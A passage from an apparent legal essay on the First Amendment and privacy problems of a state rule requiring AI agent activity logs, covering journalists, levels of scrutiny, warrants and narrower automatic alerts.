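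The judges decided these disputes under the rules on evidence, so they set no precedent on users' First Amendment rights. Still, millions of people's conversations became evidence in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with them. Duty (c) would increase that risk by requiring companies to create logs that courts could then order them to preserve. Under the Act, a hospital or law firm could no longer buy an agent that keeps no logs.

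### An agent that works for a journalist

A reporter might use an agent to scrape a police department's public web pages and transcribe interviews she has openly recorded. The recording cases and *Sandvig* would help her if the state banned that work. Duty (c) doesn't ban it, but it puts her sources, leads and leaked documents on an AI company's server.

After *Branzburg*, a journalist would find it hard to avoid a logging duty altogether by arguing that it could drive away her sources. In *Reporters Committee v. AT&T* (1978), the D.C. Circuit held that journalists had no constitutional right to notice when officials subpoenaed their phone billing records. Congress has since given journalists' own files more protection. After the Supreme Court let police search a student newspaper with a warrant in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), Congress passed a law in 1980 that bars most searches for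 material people hold in order to publish it. The copy of the log on the AI company's server probably falls outside that law, because the company isn't the one planning to publish.

The reporter's best argument is that the logging requirement fits the state's purpose poorly. The state wants logs so that it can investigate agents that cause damage, and an agent that only reads and transcribes is unlikely to send money to a fraudster. The Act could avoid most of the problem by letting customers store the logs on their own machines. Officials would then have to serve the subpoena on the reporter, who could object herself and rely on the protection that most states give journalists' sources. If her agent broke into a private database, though, her profession would make little difference, and the log would be ordinary evidence.

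### Three versions of duty (c)

A duty to keep logs inside the company would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. A court might find that the Amendment doesn't cover it. If the Amendment did apply, the court would probably use intermediate scrutiny, provided that the Act covers all agents, whatever their users discuss. The duty would probably pass, because the state has an important reason for it and limits it to six months. *Zauderer* fits badly, because the company discloses nothing to its customers. The law becomes harder to defend the more it requires companies to store. If it applied to every chatbot conversation, not just to agents that take actions, companies would have to keep a great deal that no accident investigator needs. A law that required logs only of conversations about elections would face strict scrutiny.

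Users' claims are no longer premature once an official seeks a log with a warrant or subpoena. An investigator should have little trouble getting the log of one fraudulent payment. A demand for the name of everyone who asked an agent about abortion clinics would raise the concerns in *Tattered Cover*. If it exposed a group's supporters, a court could also apply the exacting scrutiny of *Americans for Prosperity*. Colorado's highest court considered a similar demand in 2023, after police had asked Google who had searched for a particular address before a fatal fire there. It held that a suspect had a protected privacy interest in his search history, but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

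The company may object to a government demand for its logs, but it might prefer to comply without telling the user. A legislature can fix this by requiring a warrant for the content of a log, and notice to the user unless a judge agrees to delay the notice.

A logging mandate would be easiest to strike down if it sent every log straight to the state. In the bankers' case, Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records reveal people's associations and beliefs and officials could see the reports without going to a judge. The government would have had only four votes without those two justices. Agent logs reveal more than cash reports do, and a state that collected them all before it suspected anyone would repeat California's mistake with the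 charities' donor forms.

A narrower reporting duty could work. The Court upheld the requirement that banks report cash transactions over $10,000 against the banks' Fourth Amendment challenge, but found that depositors lacked standing to bring their own. A state could similarly require an automatic alert when an agent transfers more than a set sum without approval or enters a computer system without permission. The alert could give the time, the tool and the amount but none of the user's words, and officials would need a warrant to read the rest.
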